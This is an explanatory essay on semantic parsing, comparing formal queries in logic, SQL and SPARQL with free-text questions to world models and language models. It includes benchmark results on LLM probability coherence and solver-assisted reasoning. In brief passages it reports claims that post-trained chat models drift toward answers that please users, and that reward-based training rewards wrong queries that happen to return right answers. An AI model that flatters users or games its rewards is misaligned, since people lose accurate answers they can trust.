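# Semantic parsing and formal query languages as alternatives to free-text questions

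## How a question reaches a world model

Semantic parsing translates ordinary sentences into a formal language that a computer can execute or reason with. The name goes back to the 1970s, and the best-known use is in databases, where it lets people ask for records without learning the database's own language. The output may be a logical form (a formula that states the conditions under which the sentence is true), a short program, or a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. All of these are formal queries, which are questions in a language whose rules determine what counts as an answer. A free-text question reaches the system untranslated, in the words the person typed.

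The choice between translating a question into a formal language and leaving it as free text also arises for world models, systems that represent possible states of the world and assign probabilities to statements about it. A user submits a statement, such as "this drug will pass its next trial", and gets back a probability. The quality of that probability depends on how much information the system has and, less obviously, on whether the system evaluated the statement the user had in mind.

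### Whether a statement is true, and whether people would say it

One detailed plan for a world model is Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents: a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, is now developing it. The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the observed data and weights them by fit and by simplicity. The other, an inference machine, takes a question with its context and a candidate answer, and estimates the probability of that answer by averaging over the theories. (Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for the theory generator. In the wider sense, the two parts together make one.)

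From the outside, querying a world model looks simple. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is a probability of 0.05.

A language model also computes probabilities, but they are probabilities of words. Its first stage of training teaches it which words writers tend to use next. Suppose a glove manufacturer announces that its gloves are sterile, and a hundred trade websites copy the announcement. A good predictor of text will then expect "sterile" after "the gloves are", whether or not they are sterile. Bengio and colleagues point out that telling the model to make only true statements is a weak remedy, because the training text also includes people who were under orders to tell the truth but lied or got it wrong. Companies train their chat models further after this stage, but LawZero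 argues that this pulls them towards answers that please the user, which are not necessarily true.

Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this problem through its training data. A claim from an ordinary source is recorded as "source S said X", which can be true even when X is false. The plain form X is used for measurements, program outputs and proven results. It is also used for hypotheses, where the system has to estimate how probable X is as one possible cause of people saying it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A system trained on data in this form would learn a lot about the people who write that sentence, but would not necessarily assign the claim a higher probability.

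It is not yet known whether this approach works. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts, but no finished algorithm for it. In many fields, nearly all the available data are reports of what people said, so they have to assume that the system will still learn to treat the plain form as being about the world. They label this an assumption and suggest ways to test it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also allows that such a system might withhold some of what it knows, though it would not lie. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the proposal is best read as an unusually clear statement of what a world model is for, rather than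 as evidence that anyone can build one to this standard.

### Why the wording matters

Even a perfect judge of truth must know which statement to judge. In the 2026 paper, each valid statement in ordinary language names a variable that is either true or false. The paper gives "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" as examples of strings that don't name such a variable. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" qualifies because it describes a fact about a person.

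Sentences that pass this test can still have several readings. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor to have what they call semantic coverage, which means that it does not confidently rule out the reading the person intended, except where the data settle the matter by deduction. Any remaining ambiguity should then show up as a less certain probability. That seems right for a cautious system, but a person who gets a middling probability can't tell from the number alone whether the facts or the question were unclear. Bengio and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that a predictor will have semantic coverage given enough data and computation. They propose checking this with paraphrases, translations and pairs of sentences that differ in one respect.

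### Four steps from wish to answer

For example, an infection-control officer might hear that some makers of surgical supplies are under recall and that some hospitals have outbreaks of infection. The officer might then ask, "Did a recalled supplier ship to a hospital with an outbreak?"

Between the officer's worry and a number on a screen there are four steps, and something can go wrong at each.

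1. **What the person wants to know.** Presumably the officer wants to find out whether contaminated goods reached patients who then fell ill. But people often start asking before they have settled what they are after. The officer may not have decided whether a delivery from last year matters. Perhaps the urgent matter is really which hospitals to warn before they have an outbreak, and then this is the wrong question altogether.

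2. **The sentence.** Words can leave out part of what the person wants, or blur it. This sentence has no dates in it and names no product. A supplier that is under recall for faulty wheelchair brakes, and that delivered bed linen to an infected hospital three years ago, makes the answer "yes".

3. **The formal query.** A translator, human or machine, can get the sentence wrong. It might look up orders where the officer meant deliveries, or connect the recall to the hospital when it belongs to the supplier. Or the formal language may have no term for what the sentence mentions, and the translator picks the nearest one.

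4. **The answer.** The system may lack facts, or hold wrong probabilities for them, or need more time than anyone has to compute the exact result. The officer can also read too much into the answer. A "yes" to this question does not show that any shipment caused any infection.

Wrong facts at the last step have a fair chance of being noticed, since somebody may eventually check the delivery notes. Earlier mistakes are harder to catch because they produce a good answer to a different question, and nothing in the answer shows that this has happened.

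In a sense, a free-text question only hides the formal query. The system still has to settle on one reading of the words, or give some weight to several, and it does this inside a neural network, where the officer cannot inspect it.

### The question as a formula

There are several ways to get from the sentence to a formal query, from hand-written grammars to language models. The result for the officer's question, in the notation of first-order logic, is:

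∃x∃y (Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,y) ∧ Outbreak(y))

Read aloud, the query is "There is an x and a y such that x is under recall, x shipped to y, and y has an outbreak."

*Recalled*, *Shipped* and *Outbreak* are predicates. A predicate stands for a property or a relation and has a fixed number of places for the things it applies to. *Recalled* has one place and *Shipped* has two, whose order matters. Shipped(x,y) means that x sent goods to y, so swapping the letters would mean that the hospital sent goods to the supplier. The sign ∧ means "and".

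The sign ∃ is a quantifier, and it means "there is at least one". English does the same work with the little word "a", in "a recalled supplier" and "a hospital". First-order logic has one other quantifier, ∀, which means "for every". Had the officer asked whether *every* recalled supplier shipped to a hospital with an outbreak, the formula would be:

∀x (Recalled(x) → ∃y (Shipped(x,y) ∧ Outbreak(y)))

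The arrow means "if … then". This formula is true when no supplier is under recall, because then no x can break the rule. Someone who asked the question in English might be surprised to get a "yes" for that reason.

Much of the meaning sits in the repeated letters. In the original formula y occurs in both Shipped(x,y) and Outbreak(y), and this is what makes the hospital that received the goods the same hospital that has the outbreak. Take this near miss:

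∃x∃y∃z (Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,y) ∧ Outbreak(z))

This query is true whenever a recalled supplier has shipped to anyone and any hospital has an outbreak, even if the supplier never shipped to that hospital. Because it uses the right predicates, a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the right query.

### The same question in SQL

A database query can only mention what the database has a place for. The list of tables, columns and relations that a query may use is the schema. A minimal schema for the example has three tables:

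```
recalled(supplier)
shipped(supplier, hospital)
outbreak(hospital)
```

Each table plays the part of a predicate and each column is one of its places. The query is then:

```sql
SELECT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1
  FROM recalled AS r
  JOIN shipped  AS s ON s.supplier = r.supplier
  JOIN outbreak AS o ON o.hospital = s.hospital
);
```

`EXISTS` corresponds to ∃, and the two `JOIN` lines serve the same purpose as the repeated letters. The first requires the supplier in the recall table to be the supplier that shipped, and the second requires the hospital that received the shipment to be the one with the outbreak. Leaving out the condition in the second `JOIN` produces the near miss again.

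A question can also fail because the schema lacks the columns it needs, even if no one mistranslates it. None of these tables has a column for dates or products, so if the officer improves the question to "Did a supplier ship recalled gloves to a hospital in the month before its outbreak?", no query over this schema can express it. Someone has to extend the schema, or settle for the cruder question and remember that it replaced a more precise one.

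### Uncertain facts and possible worlds

An ordinary database treats its rows as true. A world model will usually be less sure: a recall may be only a rumour so far, and an outbreak may be three cases that could be a coincidence. Suppose there are two suppliers, a and b, and two hospitals, 1 and 2, and the model gives these probabilities (the numbers are fictional):

| Fact | In words | Probability |
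|---|---|---|
| Recalled(a) | Supplier a is under recall | 0.4 |
| Recalled(b) | Supplier b is under recall | 0.2 |
| Shipped(a,1) | Supplier a shipped to hospital 1 | 0.5 |
| Shipped(a,2) | Supplier a shipped to hospital 2 | 0.5 |
| Shipped(b,2) | Supplier b shipped to hospital 2 | 0.5 |
| Outbreak(1) | Hospital 1 has an outbreak | 0.3 |
| Outbreak(2) | Hospital 2 has an outbreak | 0.6 |

There is no row for Shipped(b,1), and in this example it counts as false. That is a convention, and other conventions are possible.

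These are the probabilities that the facts hold, not the shares of people who would affirm them. If supplier a denies in every interview that it ever delivered to hospital 2, the model should use those denials along with its other evidence in arriving at its 0.5.

A possible world makes each of the seven facts either true or false, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible worlds. Nothing is uncertain within a single world, so the formula is either true or false there. It is true in the world where only Recalled(a), Shipped(a,2) and Outbreak(2) are true, with a as x and hospital 2 as y. It is false in the world where only Recalled(b), Shipped(a,1) and Outbreak(1) are true, because the supplier that shipped is not the one under recall. The near miss with the extra z is false there for the same reason. However, the near miss is true and the right query is false in a world where a is the only supplier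 under recall and shipped only to hospital 1, while the only outbreak is at hospital 2.

The answer to the officer's question is the total probability of all the worlds in which the formula is true. Bengio and colleagues build their predictor's target on the same idea, that each world makes every statement either true or false and probabilities attach to sets of worlds. Their variables are an infinite set of sentences in ordinary language. Their worlds must also satisfy causal equations, so that one fact can make another more or less likely.

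The seven facts in the table have no such links. They are independent, so learning whether one holds doesn't change the probabilities of the others. This keeps the arithmetic manageable, but it is a strange assumption about recalls and infections. If the officer learned that supplier a was under recall and had shipped to hospital 2, the officer would surely think an outbreak there more likely, but in this table its probability stays at 0.6.

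## What a formal query gains over a free-text question

Turning the officer's question into a formula takes effort and adds a step that can go wrong. In return, supporters of formal queries promise that the question will keep one meaning, answers to related questions must be consistent, an engine (a program that evaluates queries by fixed rules) can work out the answer exactly, and other people can inspect and rerun the query. Some of these benefits are worth less than they were a few years ago because language models have improved.

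### One meaning for one question

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give "Every student read a book" as an example of a sentence with two correct translations:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y,x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y,x)))

The first formula is true if each student read at least one book. The second is true only if there is one book that they all read. If three students each read a different book, the first is true and the second is false. Someone answering the English sentence may read it the first way today and the second way next week. Such sentences are common. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences in translation datasets had more than one legitimate formula.

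A formula removes this kind of doubt about structure, but it doesn't fix what *Outbreak* means. If the hospitals count three linked infections as an outbreak this year and five next year, the meaning of the officer's query will change even though its symbols stay the same.

### Answers that have to agree

With the probabilities in the supplier example, the worlds in which the officer's formula is true have a total probability of about 0.21. The negation, "no recalled supplier shipped to any hospital with an outbreak", is true in all the other worlds, so the two probabilities must sum to 1 and the negation's is about 0.79. The near miss with the extra z has a probability of about 0.27. It could not be less probable than the officer's formula, because it is true in every world where that formula is true.

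English makes it easy to pick the wrong negation. "A recalled supplier did not ship to a hospital with an outbreak" sounds like the negation of what the officer asked about, but if there are two recalled suppliers, both statements can be true.

A computer can also test whether two formulas mean the same thing. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, do this with a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true or proves that there is none. They give it the combination

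(F ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬F ∧ G)

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". This is true only in a case where F and G disagree. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the two formulas are equivalent.

### How free-text probabilities behave

Free-text answers don't have to satisfy these relations. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reported an early test, in which the models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in much the same systematic ways as people's judgments do.

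Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put a price on such mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. A trader who corrects both to 0.5 makes a small profit however things turn out, and the size of the profit measures the inconsistency. If F(P) is the forecast for the statement and F(¬P) the forecast for its negation, the profit is

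−2 log( √(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(¬P)) )

which is about 0.04 here, and zero whenever the two forecasts sum to 1.

One could instead use the probability the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word), ignoring what the model states. As in the example of the sterile gloves, this number follows what people write, whether or not it is true. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that training a model to give correct answers distorts the probability in a different way. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model trained to be right as often as possible should always answer "heads", so the probability of that word moves towards 1 instead of 0.7. The probability is also split between different phrasings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

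Token probabilities would match how often events happen if the training text reported events accurately and in proportion, which it rarely does. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state a probability as part of its answer. Their argument is theoretical, and a stated probability can also be wrong.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the stated probabilities of seven frontier models in October, using the law of total probability:

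P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z)

X is the event in question, and z runs through the possible states of something the model can't see directly, such as whether a newspaper is careful or careless. P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is the case. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, given conflicting news reports and the track records of the sources. The correct values are:

```
P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)
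= 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307
```

A coherent model that gives these four numbers must also answer 0.307 when asked directly about the plant. Potash asked for each of the five numbers in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one to fit another, and measured the gap between the direct answer and the sum. Other items covered machine faults or chains of linked claims about invented people and companies. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used only words such as "usually". Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

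The gaps are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
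| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The two middle columns come from a subset of items that Potash put in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Noise is the part of the gap that changes with the wording, and the persistent gap is the part that stays. The persistent gap can exceed the first column because it uses a different kind of average, which gives more weight to large gaps. Almost everyone would read the three wordings as the same question, yet for Claude Haiku 5.5 they typically shifted the gap by the equivalent of 15 percentage points near 50%.

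The two best models' direct answers differed from their own sums by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Where probabilities had to sum to 1, as with a statement and its negation, the median error was at most 0.02 for every model. The usual argument for formal queries is therefore weak against a current model. The gaps were larger for linked claims that the records described only in words, averaging 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. When one wording of a question drew more reasoning from a model than another, the answers were no more coherent.

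A large gap is also a sign that an answer may be far from the truth. Depending on the model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with a gap of 0.1 or less. This is partly because two answers that disagree can't both be right. Even so, a user can get some of the benefit without any engine by asking a model several related questions and distrusting the answers that clash.

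These problems were small, with a handful of records each. It is hard to know whether the figure of two percentage points would hold if a world model had to keep thousands of related statements consistent. An engine that adds up the probabilities of possible worlds stays coherent on any problem it can finish.

### Solvers against reasoning in text

In 2023 Liangming Pan and colleagues published Logic-LM, and Theo Olausson and colleagues published LINC. Both systems use a language model to translate the problem into a formal language and a solver to do the deduction. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model so it can fix the translation, while LINC makes several translations and takes a majority vote. The alternative is chain of thought, in which the model reasons in ordinary language before it answers. *SymbolLKG* (2026) lists Logic-LM at 79.66% and chain of thought at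 68.11% on ProofWriter, a set of artificial rule problems. On PrOntoQA, which is also artificial but easier, it lists Logic-LM at 83.20% and chain of thought at 98.79%.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran these methods in *Prove What You Can* with five newer models, most of them small. They added FOLIO, which has expert-written premises, and the hard part of ProverQA, where a proof takes six to nine steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

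| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | LINC | Step-by-step checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA | 65.0 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 87.0 | 81.6 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The last column shows the paper's own method. The language model proposes a proof in ordinary language, a theorem prover checks each step separately, and the prover decides the answer only where the model answered "uncertain". The solver has a smaller role than in Logic-LM or LINC, and the results are better, probably because one bad clause can ruin the translation of a whole problem.

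Solvers have a much clearer advantage on large puzzles. In a zebra puzzle, clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the red house" determine who lives where and with what. Eight houses and ten properties allow about 10⁴⁶ possible assignments, and a model that reasons in text has to try options and undo them. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested five models, four of them reasoning models from 2025. The models wrote programs for a logic engine and revised them after seeing its output. On puzzles of up to 12 houses and 12 properties, average accuracy rose from 24.2% to 71.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 32.3% to 97.7%. On BoardgameQA, where the text specifies which rule wins in a conflict, average accuracy fell slightly, from 84.7% to 82.4%.

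Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, combined a 24-billion-parameter model with a solver and scored 97.9% on a standard set of 1,000 zebra puzzles. The best text-only result on the public leaderboard was 91.7%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, which is nearly two years old. In the paper's own text-only runs, the models scored far lower, but the researchers limited them to 4,096 tokens, often too few for a reasoning model to finish a hard puzzle.

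Sun and Meel's work comes closest to a test of current models. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to call solvers on SATBench, a set of puzzles about whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. It scored 97.2% on new puzzles of this kind, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (93.0%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (92.0%). On Enigmata, a broader collection it had not trained on, it scored 59.9%, behind Claude Sonnet 5 (72.5%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (70.9%).

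Translating a problem into a formal language can also make a model's answers much worse. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that GPT-4o's score on zebra puzzles rose from 28.2% to 71.7% when it wrote Python code for a solver. On EntailmentBank, where a conclusion depends partly on knowledge that the text leaves unstated, its score fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it had to write the problem in Prolog, a logic programming language. GPT-4o is an old model without long reasoning, but the same limit would apply to a new one, because a solver can only use what someone has written down.

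Even with reasoning models, a solver still has an advantage when there is a lot to search through. The advantage is small or absent when the deduction is short, and using a solver can make results much worse when the problem relies on common knowledge. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, and a solver may add less to the strongest ones. The officer's question needs almost no deduction, but an engine should still do better than a model because the question requires matching every recall against possibly millions of deliveries.

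### A query that others can run again

A hospital may have to explain, a year later, why it put a shipment in quarantine. If it kept the formula and a copy of the tables, anyone can run the query again and get the same 0.21, or change one probability to see its effect. If it asked a free-text question instead, it has only the prompt, the answer and perhaps some reasoning. The same prompt may produce a different number next time, and the model may no longer be available. Canoğlu and Qara warn that their results may not be exactly reproducible, because companies can change or retire the models.

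Writing the steps formally also lets a prover check part of the reasoning. In one experiment, the models' own verdicts on ProofWriter were right 91.3% of the time when the prover confirmed every step and 65.5% when it confirmed only some. On ProverQA the difference was smaller, 65.3% versus 57.1%.

### Why precision is not enough

The 0.21 follows exactly from seven probabilities, but those may be guesses. The engine, not the formula, guarantees that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. If a system gave the officer's formula to a language model and asked for both probabilities, they might not sum to 1.

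One compromise is to have a language model estimate the pieces and an engine combine them. In Potash's results, the sum of a model's own estimates was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The combined answer obeys the law of total probability by construction, but it inherits the errors in the pieces.

The result also depends on the translation, and Clark and Katz object that using a formal query only moves the risk of error to that step. Even strong models make translation mistakes. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), the first formula from Claude Opus 4.8 was right 90.6% of the time. If a mistake makes the translated premises contradict each other, a prover can derive any conclusion from them. This happened in 41 of the 52 cases in which Canoğlu and Qara's prover replaced "uncertain" with a wrong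 verdict.

A correct answer doesn't show that the translation was correct. When Sun and Meel stopped rewarding their model for formulas equivalent to the reference, it still got 91.2% of the SATBench puzzles right, but only 80.6% of its formulas were equivalent. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong formula will often give the right answer by luck. An officer who gets a correct "yes" from a wrong formula has no reason to check it, and may well use it again later, when the error changes the answer.

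## How a sentence is translated into a logical form or SQL

The classic method assigns each word a small piece of a formula and uses the grammar to combine the pieces. It relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. This principle explains why people can understand a question they have never heard before, and why a finite dictionary might be enough for an unlimited number of sentences. Later systems learned the pieces from examples, and neural networks then removed the need for them. Current systems generate a whole query and test it on the database.

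### Building a formula word by word

A shorter version of the officer's question is "Did a recalled supplier ship to hospital 2?" It has the same formula as the statement "A recalled supplier shipped to hospital 2", which is easier to break into parts.

The pieces are functions in the lambda calculus, a notation for writing functions without naming them. The function λx.Recalled(x) takes a thing and returns "true" if it is under recall. The λ marks x as an empty slot. Applying the function to supplier a fills the slot and gives Recalled(a). If a function has two slots, as in λx.λy.Shipped(y,x), they are filled one at a time, in this case the receiver first and then the sender.

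Each word also has a grammatical category that determines what it can combine with. In combinatory categorial grammar, N is a noun, NP is a name or a complete noun phrase, and S is a sentence. A word or phrase of category A/B combines with a B on its right to form an A, and one of category A\B combines with a B on its left to form an A.

| Words | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | (S/(S\NP))/N | λf.λg.∃x (f(x) ∧ g(x)) |
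| recalled | N/N | λf.λx.(Recalled(x) ∧ f(x)) |
| supplier | N | λx.Supplier(x) |
| shipped to | (S\NP)/NP | λx.λy.Shipped(y,x) |
| hospital 2 | NP | 2 |

The little word "a" has the most complicated entry. It takes two properties, f and g, and returns the statement that at least one thing has both. Combining neighbours step by step gives:

```
recalled supplier            λx.(Recalled(x) ∧ Supplier(x))
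a recalled supplier          λg.∃x (Recalled(x) ∧ Supplier(x) ∧ g(x))
shipped to hospital 2        λy.Shipped(y,2)
the whole sentence           ∃x (Recalled(x) ∧ Supplier(x) ∧ Shipped(x,2))
```

The category of "recalled" makes it modify the noun on its right, so it cannot modify "hospital". The formula also contains Supplier(x), which the earlier version of the query left out because only suppliers can appear in the recall table.

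The officer's full question has a second "a", in "a hospital with an outbreak", and either quantifier can come first under the grammar. The order does not affect the meaning here because both are "there is" quantifiers, but it does in "Every student read a book", where the two orders produce the two formulas given earlier. A grammar therefore often produces several candidate parses, and a separate step is needed to select one.

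### Hand-written rules

LUNAR was a prototype from the early 1970s that let geologists type English questions about the chemistry of the Apollo moon rocks. Its designer, Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, describes how it worked. A parser turned the question into a syntax tree, and hand-written rules matched parts of the tree. One rule applied when the subject was a rock sample, the verb was "have" or "contain" and the object was a chemical element, oxide or isotope. It put the subject and object into the slots of a template, so that "S10046 contains silicon" became `(CONTAIN S10046 SI02)`. "Every sample contains silicon" became:

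```
(FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ; (CONTAIN X SI02))
```

This formula was already an executable program, and it meant whatever its routines did. `CONTAIN` named a routine that looked up the chemical analyses, and Woods remarks that it resembles the English verb only because the programmers wanted a name they could remember. The rules also handled database conventions that a geologist could not be expected to know, such as recording aluminium as `AL203`.

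At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly, but the questions had to be about the database's contents and could not include comparisons. Its English grammar could be reused for a new subject, but someone had to write new rules and routines each time.

### Grammars learned from examples

To learn the rules instead, a program needs sentences paired with their correct formulas. The best-known early collection is GeoQuery. UT Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!* describes it as about 800 facts on US geography and 880 questions paired with formal queries.

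Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, used such pairs to train a system called CHILL. It began with a parser that read a sentence from left to right and could combine the pieces in far too many ways. CHILL learned rules from the examples for when each step was allowed, and the resulting parser beat an existing hand-built one. However, someone still had to supply a dictionary linking words to predicates.

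*Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2012; first published in 2005) describes a program that also learns most of its dictionary. Given "Utah borders Idaho" and the formula borders(utah, idaho), the program pairs every stretch of words with every piece of the formula. This produces the right entries along with wrong ones, such as one in which "borders" means Idaho. The program then parses each training sentence, keeps only the entries used in the best parse that produces the correct formula, adjusts their weights and repeats. On GeoQuery, this reduced the average number of candidate entries per sentence from 394 to about 5.

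The weights also rank the candidate parses. If L is a formula, T the series of steps that leads to it and S the sentence, then

P(L,T | S) = e^score(L,T) / Σ e^score(L′,T′)

A parse's score is the sum of the weights of the dictionary entries it uses, and the denominator sums over all parses of the sentence. For example, "New York" can mean the city or the state. If there are only two parses, and the city parse scores 3 while the state parse scores 2, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

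The learned grammar could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because its entry for "run" could not find a "through" at the front of the sentence. Such failures were at least visible, since the program returned no formula. It found no parse for almost a fifth of the GeoQuery test questions, but 96% of the formulas it did return were right.

### Learning from answers alone

Writing formulas for hundreds of sentences takes an expert, but many people can look up an answer such as the length of a river. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011) therefore trained a parser on questions paired with answers instead of formulas in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*. The parser searches for formulas that might fit the question, runs them on the database and adjusts its weights to favour those that return the right answer. It did better on two standard benchmarks than earlier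 systems that had learned from formulas.

This method's weakness is that it also rewards wrong queries that happen to return the right answer. If a database holds two hospitals with outbreaks and two suppliers, a query that counts suppliers gives the correct answer to "How many hospitals have an outbreak?" Training on many different questions helps, since the same mistake will seldom produce the right answer every time.

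### Neural networks and well-formed queries

Liang (2016) described the field as a fusion of logic and statistics in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*. *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention* (2016), however, presented a parser with almost no built-in logic. One neural network converts the sentence into lists of numbers, and another uses these to generate the formula one token at a time. An attention mechanism determines how much each input word influences the next token. The method needs no dictionary or grammar, so the same program can learn to generate quite different formal languages.

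This removes the record of which word produced which part of the formula. The parser also no longer fails visibly, because a network of this kind produces output for any input. That output may not even be well-formed, although a second version of the parser builds the formula as a tree, which better suits its nested structure.

Constrained decoding guarantees a well-formed result. Before the model chooses a token, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid query. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. For example, after writing `FROM recalled AS r JOIN`, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to `deliveries`, 0.3 to `shipped` and 0.1 to `outbreak`. If the schema has no table called `deliveries`, the program rules it out, which raises `shipped` to 0.75 and `outbreak` to 0.25.

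Here the constraint leads to the right table. If the schema recorded orders but not deliveries, however, the constraint would force the model to pick a table that exists, and the officer might get an answer about orders. Without the constraint, the database would return an unknown-table error, and the officer would learn that it could not answer the question.

A valid SQL query can easily be the wrong translation of a question. The near miss, which doesn't require the hospital that received the goods to be the one with the outbreak, is valid SQL. So is a query that matches supplier numbers with hospital numbers, as long as both columns hold the same type of data. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) point out in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* that only a tiny fraction of valid queries are correct for any given question. The rules of SQL can't identify the correct queries because those rules don't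 depend on the question.

### A text-to-SQL agent at work

Many of today's systems are agents, language models that can use tools and choose each step after seeing the result of the last. One example is ReFoRCE, which Hao AI Lab developed with the database company Snowflake in 2025. Newer systems change individual steps but keep a similar overall order.

The agent first has to read the schema, which is hard because the company databases in the Spider 2.0 benchmark have about 800 columns on average, compared with 27 in the first Spider. One database has a separate table of website visits for every day of a year, and its table definitions take up more than 50 megabytes. ReFoRCE groups tables with similar names and keeps one definition per group, which reduces the definitions to under 100 kilobytes.

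The next step is schema linking, which matches the words of the question to tables and columns. *AttnLink* (2026) treats this as choosing a subset of the schema, and recommends including too much rather than too little. An extra column distracts the model that writes the query only slightly, but the model has little chance of recovering a necessary column that is missing. *CHS-SQL* (2026) therefore has a model propose several lists of tables and columns, discards those it has little confidence in, and merges the rest. *MEM-SQL* (2026) starts with evidence stored from earlier work, and reads the details of the schema only if that evidence is not enough.

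The agent must also match words to the values inside the columns. "Last year" has to become a range of dates, and an outbreak may be stored as a row with the code "OB" in a general table of events. *DualSQL* (2026) assigns schema linking to a separate agent, which searches the database for keywords, looks at samples to learn how dates are formatted in a column, and runs test queries to check that two tables use the same identifiers.

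That last check could matter a great deal to the officer. Suppose the recall table writes a supplier's number as "0417" and the delivery table writes it as "417". A query that joins the two as text will run without an error but miss the match, so `EXISTS` returns "no", which the officer would take as good news.

Before drafting a query, ReFoRCE determines what form the answer should take. One question in its tests asks for the number of counties where unemployment rose while enrolment in certain health programmes fell. The answer is a single number, but a model can misread the description and return a table with a column for every figure mentioned. ReFoRCE then explores columns that look useful, first with simple queries and then with more complicated ones, and uses the results to write a draft.

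The system runs the draft query and returns any error message to the model, which revises the query. The error may come from a function that this version of SQL lacks or a column with an unexpected data type. *MEM-SQL* first validates the query in a dry run and tries to repair it if validation fails. Repair works well for mistakes that the database can detect, but the mismatched supplier numbers would not produce an error message.

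Finally, ReFoRCE runs the whole process three times in parallel and takes a vote, with the model resolving any remaining disagreement. Voting helps against random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that all three runs make, such as interpreting "ship" as "order".

According to Dave and colleagues, many of the strongest systems since 2025 also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its query returns the correct result. This is close to how Liang and colleagues trained on answers in 2011, and it has the same weakness.

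### SQL, SPARQL and first-order logic

Agents usually write SQL because organisations keep so much of their data in tables. SPARQL is the standard language for querying data stored as a graph, in which every fact links two things, as in "supplier a – shipped to – hospital 2". The officer's question in SPARQL, leaving out the lines that define the names, is:

```sparql
ASK {
  ?x :underRecall true .
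  ?x :shippedTo   ?y .
  ?y :hasOutbreak true .
}
```

The repeated `?x` and `?y` work like the repeated letters in the logical formula. The three languages are based on different assumptions about the data, even though the three versions look interchangeable.

| | SQL | SPARQL | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | Tables with fixed columns | A graph of two-way links | Any formulas, including general rules |
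| A positive answer requires | Matching rows | A matching part of the graph | A proof from the formulas |
| No delivery on record | Counts as no delivery | Leaves the matter open, though a query can test for missing links | Leaves the matter open unless a formula settles it |
| Two different identifiers | Count as two things | May refer to one thing | May refer to one thing unless a formula excludes it |

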